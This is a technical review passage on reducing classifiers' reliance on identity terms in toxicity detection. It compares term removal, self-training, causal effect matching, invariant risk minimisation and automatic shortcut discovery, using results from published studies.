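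Some changes were much larger than the average. Accuracy on toxic comments containing "gay" fell by 40 points, while accuracy on non-toxic ones rose by 19. The largest difference between terms in the share of toxic comments caught fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points, and the largest difference in the share of non-toxic comments passed fell from 20.5 to 1.8.

It is unclear how much of the 1.1-point loss comes from changes in how the classifier learns. The test comments have the same skew as the training comments, so giving up a spurious shortcut also lowers accuracy. Khani and Liang add that some comments are toxic only with certain identity terms, and that some labels are biased. For example, annotators marked "username is gay" as toxic, so a classifier that labels it harmless is scored as wrong even though it may be right.

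Their experiment with handwritten digits is cleaner because the image contains everything needed for the answer. The task was to read the left digit in a pair, and the spurious feature was the label of the right digit, which matched the left one 90% of the time. With 1,000 labelled training pairs, removing the extra label still lowered overall accuracy from 92.7% to 92.1%. Accuracy fell from 96.6% to 94.8% on matching pairs but rose from 53.4% to 64.1% on non-matching pairs.

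The gap between the two models shrank as the number of labelled pairs grew. This is the main argument against the worry that removal harms learning, and the theory supports it. In the smallest example, adding the training text (0, 1) with the label 2 would make both models exactly right. Khani and Liang did not vary the number of labelled comments in the toxicity experiment, but they used only 500, which is very few by current standards. Garg and colleagues trained on 160,000 comments and found almost no change in overall AUC, though that measure reflects little of how a model performs on comments that mention groups.

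### Self-training as a repair

Khani and Liang also propose a way to remove the terms without losing accuracy. It uses unlabelled text, which is usually much cheaper than labelled text:

1. Train a model with the group terms on the labelled texts.
2. Use this model to label a large collection of unlabelled texts.
3. Remove the group terms from all the texts and train a new model on both sets of labels.

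In the smallest example, an unlabelled text (0, 1) has s = a, so the first model gives it the label a. The new model then learns the weights [2, a] without s as an input. Khani and Liang proved that in their linear setting, with enough varied unlabelled text, the new model makes the same predictions as the first on ordinary texts. Changing only the group term no longer affects the new model's output.

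The new model also reproduces the first model's mistakes. If a = 5, it learns the same bad weight on z₂. The group term still influences predictions, but through the words that tend to appear with it. In theory, the new model would pass a test that swaps group terms and still treat groups as unequally as before.

In the photograph task, accuracy was lowest for people who wore earrings but no lipstick. Their accuracy was 33.3% with the earrings feature, 59.1% without it and 58.7% after self-training. On toxic comments, self-training recovered 0.6 of the 1.1 points of average accuracy lost. Khani and Liang attribute part of the remaining loss to biased labels and to comments in which the identity term matters. Some of the gain may come from using more text, because the published results don't include a model trained on extra text labelled by a classifier without the terms.

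### Large pretrained models

BERT has over 100 million weights, and developers often fine-tune it on only a few thousand labelled texts. Many settings of the weights therefore fit the data, and removing the term could change which one training finds. But fine-tuning starts from the pre-trained weights, which should make this effect smaller.

In a linear model, gradient descent converges to the solution closest to its starting point among those that fit the training data. Suppose the model has already learned in pre-training that both words are insults, so it starts with weights [1.5, 1.5] and no weight on s. After training on the single example, the model without s has weights [2, 1.5], and the model with s is equivalent to one with weights [2, 1.5 + 0.25a]. Removing s still hurts when a is between 0 and 4. But with a = 1, removing s raises the error in the weight on z₂ only from 0.25 to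 0.5, compared with 1 to 2 when training starts from zero. This example leaves out any association between the group term and toxicity that a real pretrained model may start with.

Making a model larger does not necessarily stop it from relying on spurious features. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that on synthetic data, large models trained from scratch misclassified about 55% of the worst group, compared with 28.5% for the best smaller model. The large models relied on the spurious feature and memorised the exceptions. When the researchers replaced that feature with noise, a large model made the fewest errors on the worst group, so removal can be especially helpful for large models. In question answering, by contrast, *Think Twice* (2023) found that more pre-training data and larger pretrained models seemed to reduce reliance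 on shortcuts.

Direct tests of removal on pretrained classifiers give mixed results. In *Contextualizing Hate Speech Classifiers with Post-hoc Explanation*, Kennedy, Jin and colleagues (2020) trained BERT on about 24,000 posts from Gab, a social network with a lot of hate speech. Deleting 25 group identifiers from the posts lowered its F1 score, which combines the share of hateful posts caught with the share of flagged posts that are hateful, from 67.9 to 63.4. Accuracy on news articles that mention groups and are presumably harmless rose from 77.8% to 89.8%. On a smaller dataset from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, deleting ten identifiers changed neither figure much.

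Lost information could explain the drop on Gab, since deleting the identifiers can hide the fact that a post attacks a group at all. Kennedy and colleagues also tried a gentler method that keeps the identifiers in the text. For each identifier w, they estimate φ(w), the average change in the hate score when w disappears while the words around it vary. They then add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

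loss + α Σ φ(w)².

This makes the model rely less on an identifier by itself, but still allows it to use the identifier in combination with its context. With α = 0.1, the F1 score was 69.5, slightly above ordinary training, and accuracy on the news articles was 83.2%. Raising α to 1 lowered the F1 score to 66.7 and raised accuracy on the news articles to 90.1%. The higher setting produced about as few false alarms as deletion did, with a smaller loss on hate speech.

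*fairBERTs* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) provides a more informative test. Its 9,000 training comments linked women with toxicity and men with harmless text, but its test comments were balanced so that gender didn't predict toxicity. Losing the shortcut should therefore not have lowered test accuracy. Yet masking gender words in both training and testing lowered BERT's accuracy from 93.3% to 89.1%, and that of RoBERTa, a similar model, from 92.0% to 89.4%. On sentiment in business reviews, the same masking left accuracy at about 99%. The loss on toxicity must come from real information in the gender words, from changed learning or from both, but the experiment doesn't show which.

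Removal can also raise accuracy. In *NLPGuard*, Greco, Zhou and colleagues (2024) found that 23% of the words most predictive of toxicity for a BERT classifier referred to protected attributes such as race and religion. They identified these words automatically, changed the training texts that contained them and retrained the model. The model's reliance on such words fell by 60%, and its accuracy rose by 0.8%.

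Researchers could test whether removing group terms lowers accuracy by discarding information or by changing how the model learns. They could train the same pretrained model with and without the terms on increasing amounts of labelled text. If the accuracy gap disappears as the data grow, that would suggest removal changed how the model learns. A gap that levels off would suggest the terms carried information about the labels, some of which may reflect bias in the labelling.

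The mechanism doesn't arise in the same way when a site asks a language model for a verdict, because there is no small labelled dataset to fit, but the dependence on group terms remains. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested four language models that all scored above 95% in balanced accuracy on a standard hate speech test. Changing only the group named in a hateful sentence template reversed the verdict for 10.5% of templates with the worst model and 0.9% with the best.

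Removing the terms from the input is also harder for a general-purpose model. *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs* (2024) gives the example of a sentence about Alice, who found a trip to South America easy because of her childhood in Portugal. Deleting "Portugal" makes the sentence ungrammatical, and other ways of hiding Alice's origin distort it.

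## Matching a term's estimated effect instead of removing it

Ordinary training lets a classifier rely on a group term as heavily as helps it fit the training data, while removing the term stops the classifier from using it at all. In *Controlling Learned Effects to Reduce Spurious Correlations in Text Classifiers*, Bansal and Sharma (2023) propose a method between these two, called Feature Effect Augmentation. They estimate how much a feature of the text changes the label, then train the classifier so that the feature changes its prediction by the same amount.

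Their main example is the rating that some film reviewers include in their reviews. A rating like "8/10" misleads a classifier when the review is negative overall, but it helps when the rest of the text is ambiguous. The earlier comparison of three predictors showed that effect matching can beat both alternatives on new data when the effect is estimated correctly, which is hard to do with real text.

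### The effect to be estimated

Bansal and Sharma start from a causal graph, a diagram of what influences what. A writer's unobserved intent, C, shapes the whole text. They split the text into T, the feature of interest (1 if present, 0 if absent), and X, everything else. Annotators read both parts and choose the label Y.

T and X are correlated because both depend on the writer's intent. For example, someone who wants to insult gay people may write "gay" and also swear. The average causal effect, also called the average treatment effect, leaves this correlation out:

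τ = E_X[E(Y | X, do(T = 1)) − E(Y | X, do(T = 0))].

Here do(T = 1) means adding the feature to the text without changing anything else. Comparing texts with the same X and different T would in principle give the effect, but two real comments almost never differ in a single word, so the effect has to be estimated from similar contexts.

The invented counts below have only two kinds of context. In both, adding the term raises the chance of toxicity by 20 percentage points.

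| Context | With the term | Without the term |
|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 72 of 90 toxic (80%) | 6 of 10 toxic (60%) |
| Calm | 3 of 10 toxic (30%) | 9 of 90 toxic (10%) |

Overall, 75% of the comments with the term are toxic, compared with 15% of the others. This raw difference of 60 points is three times the true effect.

### Direct, propensity and Riesz estimates

The direct estimate is the average of g(X, 1) − g(X, 0), the change in the output of an ordinary classifier g when the term is added. If the classifier has learned to rely only on the term, predicting 0.75 with it and 0.15 without it, the direct estimate is 60 points and repeats the error it was meant to correct.

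Another approach uses the propensity P(X), the probability that the term appears in a given context. Here it is 0.9 in aggressive comments and 0.1 in calm ones. Each comment gets the weight

α = T / P(X) − (1 − T) / (1 − P(X)),

which is large for comments that break the usual pattern. A calm comment with the term gets a weight of 10, and an aggressive one with the term gets about 1.1. Averaging α × Y over all 200 comments gives (80 + 30 − 60 − 10) / 200 = 0.20, the correct effect.

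A doubly robust estimate combines the two:

average of [g(X, 1) − g(X, 0)] + average of [α × (Y − g)].

The second part uses the classifier's errors to correct the first. In the example, this correction is −0.40, which lowers the direct estimate from 0.60 to 0.20. Chernozhukov, Newey and colleagues (2021) show in *RieszNet and ForestRiesz* that the remaining bias depends on the average product of the error in g and the error in α, so the estimate is right if either g or α is right.

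Propensities are hard to use with text because many words almost never occur in many contexts. Bansal and Sharma give the example of "kill" in a text about a happy event. If only one of the 100 calm comments contained the term, that comment's weight would be 100, and changing its label would move the estimate by 50 points. Small errors in the propensity also matter a lot, since mistaking 0.01 for 0.02 halves the weight.

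Bansal and Sharma therefore use the Riesz estimator of Chernozhukov and colleagues, named after a theorem about when suitable weights exist. It keeps the doubly robust formula but learns α directly, as the function that minimises

E[α(X, T)² − 2(α(X, 1) − α(X, 0))].

In a context where a share p of the texts contain the term, this expression equals pa₁² + (1 − p)a₀² − 2(a₁ − a₀), where a₁ and a₀ are the weights with and without the term. It is smallest at a₁ = 1/p and a₀ = −1/(1 − p), the same weights as before. The practical advantage is that the network never divides by a small, uncertain probability. But this method can't supply comparisons that the data don't contain.

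In Bansal and Sharma's version, one BERT model feeds two output layers, one for the label and one for the weight. The learned weights look sensible on comments containing "kill". Two comments with other violent language around the word got weights of 1.7 and 1.9, while two with less violent wording got about 6.1.

### How accurate the estimates are

Nobody knows the true effect of a real word, so Bansal and Sharma tested the estimators on an artificial one. They put "Treated" or "Untreated" in front of comments from Civil Comments and redrew the labels to give the word a known effect. They also made "Treated" appear mostly in comments that another classifier flagged as toxic. Overlap is the share of comments that break this pattern. The table shows the estimators' average error, in percentage points, when the true effect was 50 points.

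| Model and overlap | Direct | Propensity | Riesz |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 1% | 20.4 | 47.3 | 1.4 |
| BERT, 10% | 11.6 | 13.2 | 0.1 |
| DistilBERT, 1% | 17.0 | 61.9 | 15.6 |
| DistilBERT, 10% | 7.5 | 17.1 | 2.7 |

The Riesz estimator was clearly the best in most settings, but with DistilBERT and little overlap it was barely better than the direct estimate. Frees and Pollack (2025) argue in *CausalSent* that such low overlap is the realistic case for text. They rebuilt the method for film reviews and estimated that the word "love" raises the chance of a positive label by 2.9 points, compared with a raw correlation of 18.4 points. The lower figure is plausible because, in the reviews they sampled, "love" was mostly neutral or referred to something other than the film.

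Their other tests show that such estimates depend heavily on the model, how it is trained and the dataset. With a simple output layer for sentiment, they estimated a true effect of 50 points as 46.5 on average, but with a deeper layer the estimate was 3. When they also trained the underlying language model, some estimates exceeded 100 points, which is impossible for a yes-or-no label. The settings that worked on reviews overestimated effects on Civil Comments by a factor of about 1.5 to 3.

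Frees and Pollack recommend tuning the method on inserted words with known effects before applying it to real ones. This is sensible, but settings that work for "artichoke", one of their inserted words, may not work for "gay", because an inserted word has no history of use in particular contexts and has the same effect wherever it appears.

More recent research addresses the same difficulties. *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation* (Zhang and Cai, 2025) reduces each text to the few words needed to account for confounding, which makes extreme weights less common. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) defines the effect of one attribute as an average over all possible variations of the rest of the text, and warns that leaving out relevant context biases the estimate. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) deals with generated texts,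 where trying to change one feature may also change others.

### Training the classifier to match

Suppose a developer has an estimated effect τ for a term. The simplest way to impose it on a classifier f is to add a penalty to the ordinary loss:

loss + λ × (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0) − τ)².

With several terms, the method averages the penalty over them. Setting τ to zero turns each term's penalty into λ × (f(X, 1) − f(X, 0))², which penalises any change in the prediction when the term changes. Ordinary debiasing is therefore a special case of effect matching, and this form of the penalty closely resembles the logit pairing of Garg and colleagues. Bansal and Sharma suggest setting τ to zero when fairness requires it.

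For their main results they used augmented texts instead of the penalty. As in counterfactual data augmentation (CDA), each text gets a copy with the feature switched, but some copies also get a new label. If τ is positive, adding the feature can only change labels from harmless to toxic. If a share p of the texts without the feature are harmless, the method labels a random fraction τ/p of the copies of those harmless texts toxic, which raises the toxic share by τ. When it removes the feature, it changes toxic labels to harmless ones in the same way.

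Take the earlier example of 200 comments, half with "gay" and half with "straight", where the word's average effect was 10 points.

| Training data | Toxic with "gay" | Toxic with "straight" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals only | 60 of 100 (60%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 50 points |
| Copies with the label kept (CDA) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 70 of 200 (35%) | 0 points |
| Copies with labels matched to the effect | 80 of 200 (40%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | 10 points |

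These counts give copies and originals equal weight, but Bansal and Sharma gave each copy only a tenth of the weight of an original. In the example, that would leave a difference of about 43 points with matched labels and 41 with kept labels, so neither version would remove much of the correlation. This may be one reason the two versions performed so similarly in their experiments on comments.

### One average for every context

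A single estimate can't show that the word's effect differs between "That's so gay" and "Some people are gay". In the example, changing the word changes the correct label in 20 of the 200 contexts and leaves it the same in the other 180, so the average effect of 10 points is wrong for every context.

The penalty makes this worse. Let d be the amount by which the term shifts a classifier's prediction in a given context. Then

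average of (d − τ)² = (variance of d) + (average of d − τ)².

A perfect classifier has d = 1 in the 20 contexts and d = 0 elsewhere. Its average shift is correct, but its penalty is the variance of d, which is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. Ordinary debiasing, with τ = 0, would give it almost the same penalty, 0.10. A classifier that adds 10 points for "gay" in every comment would have no penalty, even though it is wrong about the word every time. The penalty therefore discourages a classifier from learning when the word matters, though the ordinary loss encourages it to.

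Similarly, effect matching reproduces the average effect in the augmented labels but mislabels more individual comments than CDA does. In the example, CDA mislabels 20 copies. Effect matching switches ten toxic and ten harmless labels at random. On average, this corrects only about three of the 20 wrong labels and makes about 17 right ones wrong, so around 33 copies end up mislabelled.

Estimating a separate effect for each kind of context would address this, and Frees and Pollack suggest it as future work. But it would require more comparable texts in each context, and these are already scarce.

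### Results on comments and reviews

Bansal and Sharma trained classifiers on two real datasets. In Civil Comments, they strengthened the link between the word "kill" and toxicity by discarding 95% of the comments with "kill" that another classifier had labelled harmless. In film reviews, they replaced high numerical ratings with the word "Treated" and deleted low ones, so that "Treated" predicted the sentiment with 90% accuracy. The estimated effects were about 16 points for "kill" and 53 points for the rating.

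The table shows BERT's total and average group accuracy in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Training | Comments, total | Comments, average group | Reviews, total | Reviews, average group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 79.38 | 65.24 | 88.98 | 56.25 |
| Effect matching | 79.66 | 66.25 | 89.38 | 63.36 |
| Zero effect | 78.87 | 65.88 | 89.33 | 68.00 |
| Feature deleted | 78.40 | 66.02 | 78.71 | 76.83 |
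| Group DRO | 73.22 | 67.11 | 82.25 | 73.40 |

On comments, effect matching had the highest total accuracy of these five, 0.79 points above the zero-effect version. Its average group accuracy was also 0.37 points higher than the zero-effect version's, but that difference is about as large as its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance. Bansal and Sharma conclude that effect matching offers the best trade-off and that fully removing a feature's effect is substantially worse. The comparison is the most direct evidence that debiasing can remove useful signal, but both differences are small.

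Harmless comments that contain "kill" matter most here, because a classifier that relies on the shortcut mislabels them as toxic. The published percentages imply that the test set had only 46 of them, so one comment changes average group accuracy by about half a point. Standard training classified only 5.8% of them correctly, effect matching only 10.1% and zero effect only 11.6%. Group DRO classified 44.9% correctly but lost about six points of total accuracy.

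The ranking reverses on reviews. Zero effect had almost the same total accuracy as effect matching and a clearly higher average group accuracy. Deleting the feature raised average group accuracy further but lowered total accuracy by about ten points. Bansal and Sharma point out that the causal graph is unknown for reviews, so their assumptions may not hold there.

They also ran all the experiments with DistilBERT and included the artificial dataset. Effect matching had the higher total accuracy in all six combinations of model and dataset, but zero effect had the higher average group accuracy in three of them.

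The consistent advantage in total accuracy is hard to interpret because the test data contain the same correlation as the training data, so relying on the shortcut raises accuracy. Average group accuracy is more informative about new data, since it equals the accuracy on a test set where all four groups are the same size and the feature no longer predicts the label. No method is clearly better on that measure.

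None of the three features was a group term either. "Kill" describes violence, a rating records the reviewer's opinion, and "Treated" has an effect by construction. A classifier probably needs such features, but the results are little evidence of how much it needs "she" or "gay".

### The estimated effects of "gay" and "black"

Bansal and Sharma estimated the effects of some group terms in Civil Comments, but they didn't train a classifier to match those estimates. The data were balanced, so about half the comments were toxic.

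| Word | Share of comments with it that are toxic | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| gay | 66% | 22.3 points |
| racist | 75% | 14.6 points |
| black | 69% | 12.9 points |
| white | 67% | 9.9 points |
| hate | 68% | 5.8 points |
| guys | 58% | 0.1 points |

The result for "guys" is the desired one, since the word is more common in toxic comments but surely doesn't make them toxic. Bansal and Sharma also expected "gay" and "black" to have no effect, and suggest that the high estimates may reveal biased annotators. If so, effect matching would teach a classifier to raise its toxicity score by about 22 points whenever "gay" appears, because the estimates measure a word's effect on the annotated label and not on the intended label, which a fair classifier should follow.

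The high estimate for "gay" has other possible explanations. It compares comments with and without the word, so it doesn't measure the difference between "gay" and "straight". Many hateful comments stop being hateful once they no longer name a group, and this alone would give any group term a positive effect. Insults like "That's so gay" would add to that effect. The estimates may also be too high, as Frees and Pollack found with their own model on the same source of comments, and it is odd that the estimate for "gay" is almost four times the estimate for "hate".

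A developer can't tell from the number alone which explanation is right. *Causal Effects of Linguistic Properties* (2020) makes the related, more general point that because the outcome comes from readers, an estimate has to account for how they perceive the language. Before matching the estimate for "gay", a developer would have to check the labels for prejudice. Bansal and Sharma leave matching effects on corrected labels to future work.

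### Race as the feature

*Causal Effect Regularization* (Kumar, Deshpande and Sharma, 2023) extended the idea from single words to attributes such as race. Its method, AutoACER, takes a list of attributes that doesn't specify which are spurious. It estimates each attribute's effect and penalises the classifier for departing from the estimates. An attribute with no effect should then lose its influence on the classifier, and an error in the estimate should do less harm than misclassifying the attribute as spurious or causal.

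If annotators judge only the text, the effect of an attribute A follows from two quantities:

P(Y | do(A)) = Σ P(Y | X) × P(X | do(A)), summed over texts X.

Estimating the effect of changing an attribute requires the distribution of texts that results from the change and the probability of each label for a given text. Rewritten texts provide the distribution, but the label probabilities have to come from a model that learns from the same skewed data as any other classifier.

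For race, they used 10,000 tweets from the Twitter dialect dataset and asked GPT-3.5 to rewrite each tweet in the other dialect. They varied how often the tweet's mood matched the race inferred from its dialect, from 50% (no association) to 99%. They also used the Civil Comments dataset, where they removed references to race or gender by deleting words that appeared on a list. The table gives the estimated effects in percentage points.

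| Attribute and dataset | 50% match | 70% match | 90% match | 99% match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race, tweets | 2 | 12 | 27 | 37 |
| Race, Civil Comments | 6 | 9 | 18 | 27 |
| Gender, Civil Comments | 1 | 9 | 12 | 18 |

An author's race doesn't change the mood of a tweet, so the first row should be close to zero throughout. Instead, the estimate grew with the spurious correlation, so it was least accurate when developers would need it most. One reason may be that Kumar and colleagues left out the correction term of the doubly robust formula, because it had made the estimates worse on a synthetic dataset.

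The rewritten texts are another weakness. GPT-3.5 turned a tweet about a restaurant into a caricature of African American English and added an exclamation mark and a hashtag, either of which could affect the perceived mood. The list of race words for Civil Comments includes "obama", "trump" and "john", so deleting them removes much more than information about race.

Despite the poor estimates, AutoACER made the classifiers less sensitive to race than any other method tested. On tweets, however, its average group accuracy was about the same as with ordinary training. A rival method based on CDA had better average group accuracy but was more sensitive to race than ordinary training, so its gain in accuracy can't have come from ignoring race. On Civil Comments, AutoACER and the rival method improved on ordinary training by similar amounts.

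Kumar and colleagues explain the robustness with a theorem in which the estimates don't have to be accurate as long as they rank the attributes correctly. If the estimated effects of causal attributes exceed those of spurious ones by a large enough margin, a classifier that uses only causal attributes does better on the training objective than the standard one that uses both. The proof assumes a linear classifier and a fixed representation with separate features for each attribute. It also uses a different penalty, which is heavier on attributes with smaller estimated effects, so the theorem doesn't directly cover matching.

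The experiments don't fit this explanation well. In one synthetic dataset, the estimated effect at the strongest correlation was 70 points for the spurious attribute and 29 for the causal one. AutoACER still worked despite this wrong ranking. Even when Kumar and colleagues set the spurious attribute's effect to 100 points, the method worked, and the classifier's sensitivity to that attribute stayed near zero.

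The published formula suggests a simpler reason. It compares each text with its rewritten version and subtracts the same effect τ, whether the rewriting added the attribute or took it away. If d is the change in the prediction when the attribute is added, and both directions are equally common, the average penalty is

½(d − τ)² + ½(−d − τ)² = d² + τ².

This is smallest at d = 0 for every value of τ. If the experiments used the formula as printed, AutoACER was pushing every effect towards zero, and its results are evidence for ordinary debiasing rather than effect matching. Reversing the sign of τ when the attribute is removed would avoid this problem.

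AutoACER also has no guarantee when the label causes the text, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge. Biographies are one such case.

### Limiting the use of gender

A developer can also allow some use of group information without estimating any effects. *Controlling Bias Exposure for Fair Interpretable Predictions* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2022) penalises a classifier for using a word only if the word reveals gender more strongly than a set limit. The paper gives the example "He is a congressman and he is good at singing". Hiding every word that suggests gender would also hide "congressman", and a classifier might then conclude the person is a singer.

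The method has three steps:

1. Train one model to select the words in each text that best predict gender.
2. Train a second model to select the words that best predict the label, and to classify the text from those words alone.
3. Penalise the second model for selecting words that the first one found highly revealing.

If a model selects a word with probability p, the word's energy is −ln(1 − p), which is 0.69 for p = 0.5 and 2.30 for p = 0.9. Let e be a word's energy for the task, b its energy for gender and A the threshold. The penalty for the word is

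e + (b − A) if b > A, and zero otherwise.

Words below the threshold are not penalised. A word that reveals more about gender is penalised, so the classifier keeps it only if it improves the predictions enough to outweigh the penalty. Setting A to its minimum would penalise every word that reveals gender.

On 125,071 comments that mention gender, the new method kept the F1 score for toxicity at 0.73, while the F1 score for predicting gender from the selected words fell from 0.56 to 0.37. Adversarial training reduced the gender score further, to 0.22, but lowered the toxicity score to 0.46. On Bias in Bios, the new method reduced the average gender gap from 18.4 to 5.4 points, while accuracy fell only from 81.3% to 79.6%.

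These results suggest that much of the accuracy lost to stronger methods is avoidable. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because He and colleagues used an older kind of network but took their figures for iterative null-space projection from Ravfogel and colleagues' published results for BERT. The low gender scores may also overstate how much gender information was removed, since they come from a classifier trained before the debiasing. A classifier trained afterwards might find gender cues in the remaining words.

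The method also scores a word by how useful it is on the training data, and a word can be useful because it changes the label or only because it often appears with that label. In one comment about admitting "only homosexuals, families and orphans" as refugees, the debiased classifier stopped using "lip" but kept "homosexuals" as evidence of toxicity. He et al. consider this fair because the word is common in homophobic comments. By the same reasoning, a classifier could keep using "gay" in "Some people are gay".

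## How debiased classifiers perform on data from new sources

The third premise of the worry about lost signal is that a debiased classifier does worse on new data than one that still treats a term such as "gay" as evidence of toxicity. Whether this is true depends on how the new data differ from the old. A classifier that relies on "gay" does well as long as hostile comments keep naming gay people.

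### Two kinds of shift

In a correlation shift, the link between group and label changes but the texts themselves stay similar. For example, toxic comments about gay people may become more or less common while their wording stays the same. In a source shift, the texts come from another platform, topic or period, so the wording changes too, and sometimes the label's meaning also changes. Real shifts often combine the two.

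Write A for a classifier's accuracy on one combination of label and group, and π for that combination's share of the new data. After a pure correlation shift,

accuracy on new data = Σ π × A, summed over the four combinations.

The accuracies stay fixed and only the shares change, so old data are enough to predict the result. The invented classifier from the start had accuracies of 90% on toxic comments with "gay", 60% on harmless ones with "gay", 80% on other toxic comments and 95% on other harmless ones. It scored 91.2% overall because harmless comments with "gay" made up only 6% of the data. On a forum where they make up 46%, and other harmless comments 40% instead of 80%, it would score

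0.04 × 90% + 0.46 × 60% + 0.10 × 80% + 0.40 × 95% = 77.2%.

Average and worst-group accuracy therefore predict performance well under correlation shifts, but much less well under source shifts, in which the four accuracies themselves change.

Most tests so far have involved correlation shifts, including Veitch and colleagues' tests on product reviews and a test that removed gender features from a classifier that distinguishes professors from nurses.

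### Invariant risk minimisation on toxic comments

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) trains a classifier to use evidence that predicts the label equally well in several training sources, called environments. It doesn't require a list of group terms. If a term is more strongly linked to toxicity on one forum than on another, the classifier should learn not to rely on it.

Let R be a classifier's average loss in one environment, and let w be a number that multiplies all its logits. The practical version of IRM minimises

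Σ [R + λ × (slope of R with respect to w, at w = 1)²], summed over the environments.

The slope is zero when neither raising nor lowering the classifier's confidence would reduce its loss. The penalty therefore favours classifiers whose confidence is right in every environment.

Suppose that mentioning a group matches toxicity 80% of the time on one forum and 90% on another. A classifier that relies only on the mention and is always 85% confident is slightly overconfident on the first forum and underconfident on the second. The slopes of its loss on the two forums are 0.087 and −0.087, so the IRM penalty is 0.015λ. Another feature might match toxicity 75% of the time on both forums, which allows a penalty of zero. Its ordinary loss, summed over the two forums, is higher, at 1.12 compared with 0.85, so ordinary training selects the group mention. With λ = 100, the penalty adds 1.5 to the group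 mention's loss, and IRM selects the other feature.

Adragna, Madras and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness and Robustness in Invariant Learning*, tested invariant risk minimisation (IRM) on the Civil Comments dataset. They built two training environments. In the first, 80% of toxic comments and 20% of harmless ones were about a chosen group, and in the second, 90% and 10% were. They reversed the link in the test environment, where only 10% of toxic comments were about the group. Half the comments in each environment were toxic. The classifiers were logistic regressions on sentence vectors from a pretrained model.

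The table shows accuracy in per cent, except in the last two columns, which give the distance from equalised odds on the reversed data. This distance is the average of the gap in false alarms and the gap in misses, in percentage points.

| Group | Similar data, ordinary | Similar data, IRM | Reversed data, ordinary | Reversed data, IRM | Gap, ordinary | Gap, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 85.3 | 80.6 | 48.2 | 58.1 | 49.6 | 29.8 |
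| Muslim | 84.7 | 81.1 | 48.6 | 57.0 | 48.8 | 32.5 |
| LGBTQ | 84.4 | 78.7 | 55.7 | 60.5 | 38.2 | 23.6 |
| Neurodiverse | 83.0 | 80.3 | 63.0 | 62.5 | 26.9 | 25.0 |

For three of the four groups, IRM lowered accuracy on data like the training data but raised both accuracy and fairness on data where the spurious link was reversed. This is evidence against the third premise, at least for this kind of shift. But the gains were modest, given that guessing would be right 50% of the time and Adragna and colleagues estimate that a classifier free of the spurious link could reach about 80%. They also chose the settings for both methods partly by accuracy on the reversed data, which a developer would not have in advance.

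To check that IRM relied less on group membership, the researchers added an explicit marker of it to each comment's vector. Accuracy on the reversed data fell by 8 to 16 points with ordinary training, but by only 1.5 to 5.7 points with IRM.

It is less clear what IRM relied on instead. Adragna and colleagues repeated the test with simpler vectors, using either the sum or the average of a comment's word vectors. The two point in the same direction, but the sum tends to be larger for longer comments. With sums, IRM classified 62.3% of the reversed data correctly. With averages, it was right 50% of the time on both the training-like and the reversed data, no better than guessing. They infer that the invariant feature was the comment's length, which doesn't make a comment toxic.

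That inference is uncertain. Averaging also makes the inputs much smaller, and the training penalised large weights, so the classifier may not have used the words at all. If the inference is right, the classifier became robust to a correlation shift by using a feature that can fail under a source shift. The gain would probably disappear on Twitter, as Adragna and colleagues point out, because the platform limits the length of posts.

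IRM is also unreliable in simpler tests. Adragna and colleagues cite 66.9% accuracy for IRM and 17% for ordinary training in a well-known experiment with coloured digits, where the link between colour and label reverses at test time. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) reports a similar test with 5,000 images per environment, in which ordinary training reached 27.2% and IRM did worse. The paper's explanation is that IRM enforces an invariance that doesn't fit how these data arose, which is much like choosing the wrong penalty in Veitch and colleagues' theory. *Balancing Robustness and Fairness via Partial Invariance* adds that IRM performs worse when the environments have too little in common for a useful invariant feature to exist.

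### Finding shortcuts automatically

Recent methods try to find the shortcuts first and then reduce the classifier's reliance on them. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, do this in four steps:

1. A language model reads training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short test that a computer can run, such as whether a text contains certain words.
2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
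3. A language model edits texts to remove a pattern without changing the correct label. If the classifier's score for the associated label drops, the classifier was using the pattern.
4. The patterns define groups of texts, and retraining uses equal numbers from each group.

On Civil Comments, the procedure selected ten patterns. Six contained identity terms, and these covered six of the eight groups the annotators had marked, all except men and women. The best repair retrained only the network's last layer on the balanced groups, with the rest of the network frozen. This leaves the representation unchanged, so the classifier can still use a group term where it helps.

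The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on the worst of the 16 combinations of label and group. The repairs for RoBERTa use all ten patterns, while those for BERT use only the nine that also passed a stricter version of the third step, which required the edit to remove one pattern and leave the others in place.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.0 | 55.7 |
| Last layer retrained on balanced groups | 71.8 | 72.1 |
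| Product of experts | 66.0 | 64.9 |
| LEACE | 65.4 | 64.6 |

Retraining the last layer raised BERT's worst-group accuracy by about 13 points and lowered its average accuracy from 92.6% to 91.0%. The resulting worst-group accuracy was slightly above the 70.1% that earlier researchers had reached with hand-labelled groups. Before retraining, RoBERTa had lower worst-group accuracy than BERT despite having had more pre-training, so the extra pre-training didn't stop it from linking identity with toxicity.

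One of the ten patterns was derogatory language, which is real evidence of toxicity. The third step shows that a classifier relies on a pattern but doesn't show whether it should, so balancing the data this way could also weaken a useful signal.

The results for the product of experts suggest such a loss. This method trains a weak model on the shortcuts alone, so that the main model mainly learns what the weak one can't predict. Ravuru and Srivastava compared two versions for BERT. One used the nine patterns as shortcuts, and the other used ten words chosen by simple statistics, all of them insults and none of them identity terms. Using the nine patterns suppressed the link between identity and toxicity, which made the classifier more accurate on harmless comments about all eight groups but less accurate on toxic comments about all eight. Its worst-group accuracy was 66.0%, compared with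 69.3% for the version based on insults.

The results above all concern comments from one source. The same study also trained classifiers on MultiNLI sentence pairs, where the shortcuts are word overlap and negation, and tested them on other datasets. One of these, HANS, was built so that word overlap is misleading, so it mainly tests a correlation shift. The best method, a variant of the product of experts, raised BERT's accuracy on HANS from 52.4% to 65.0%.

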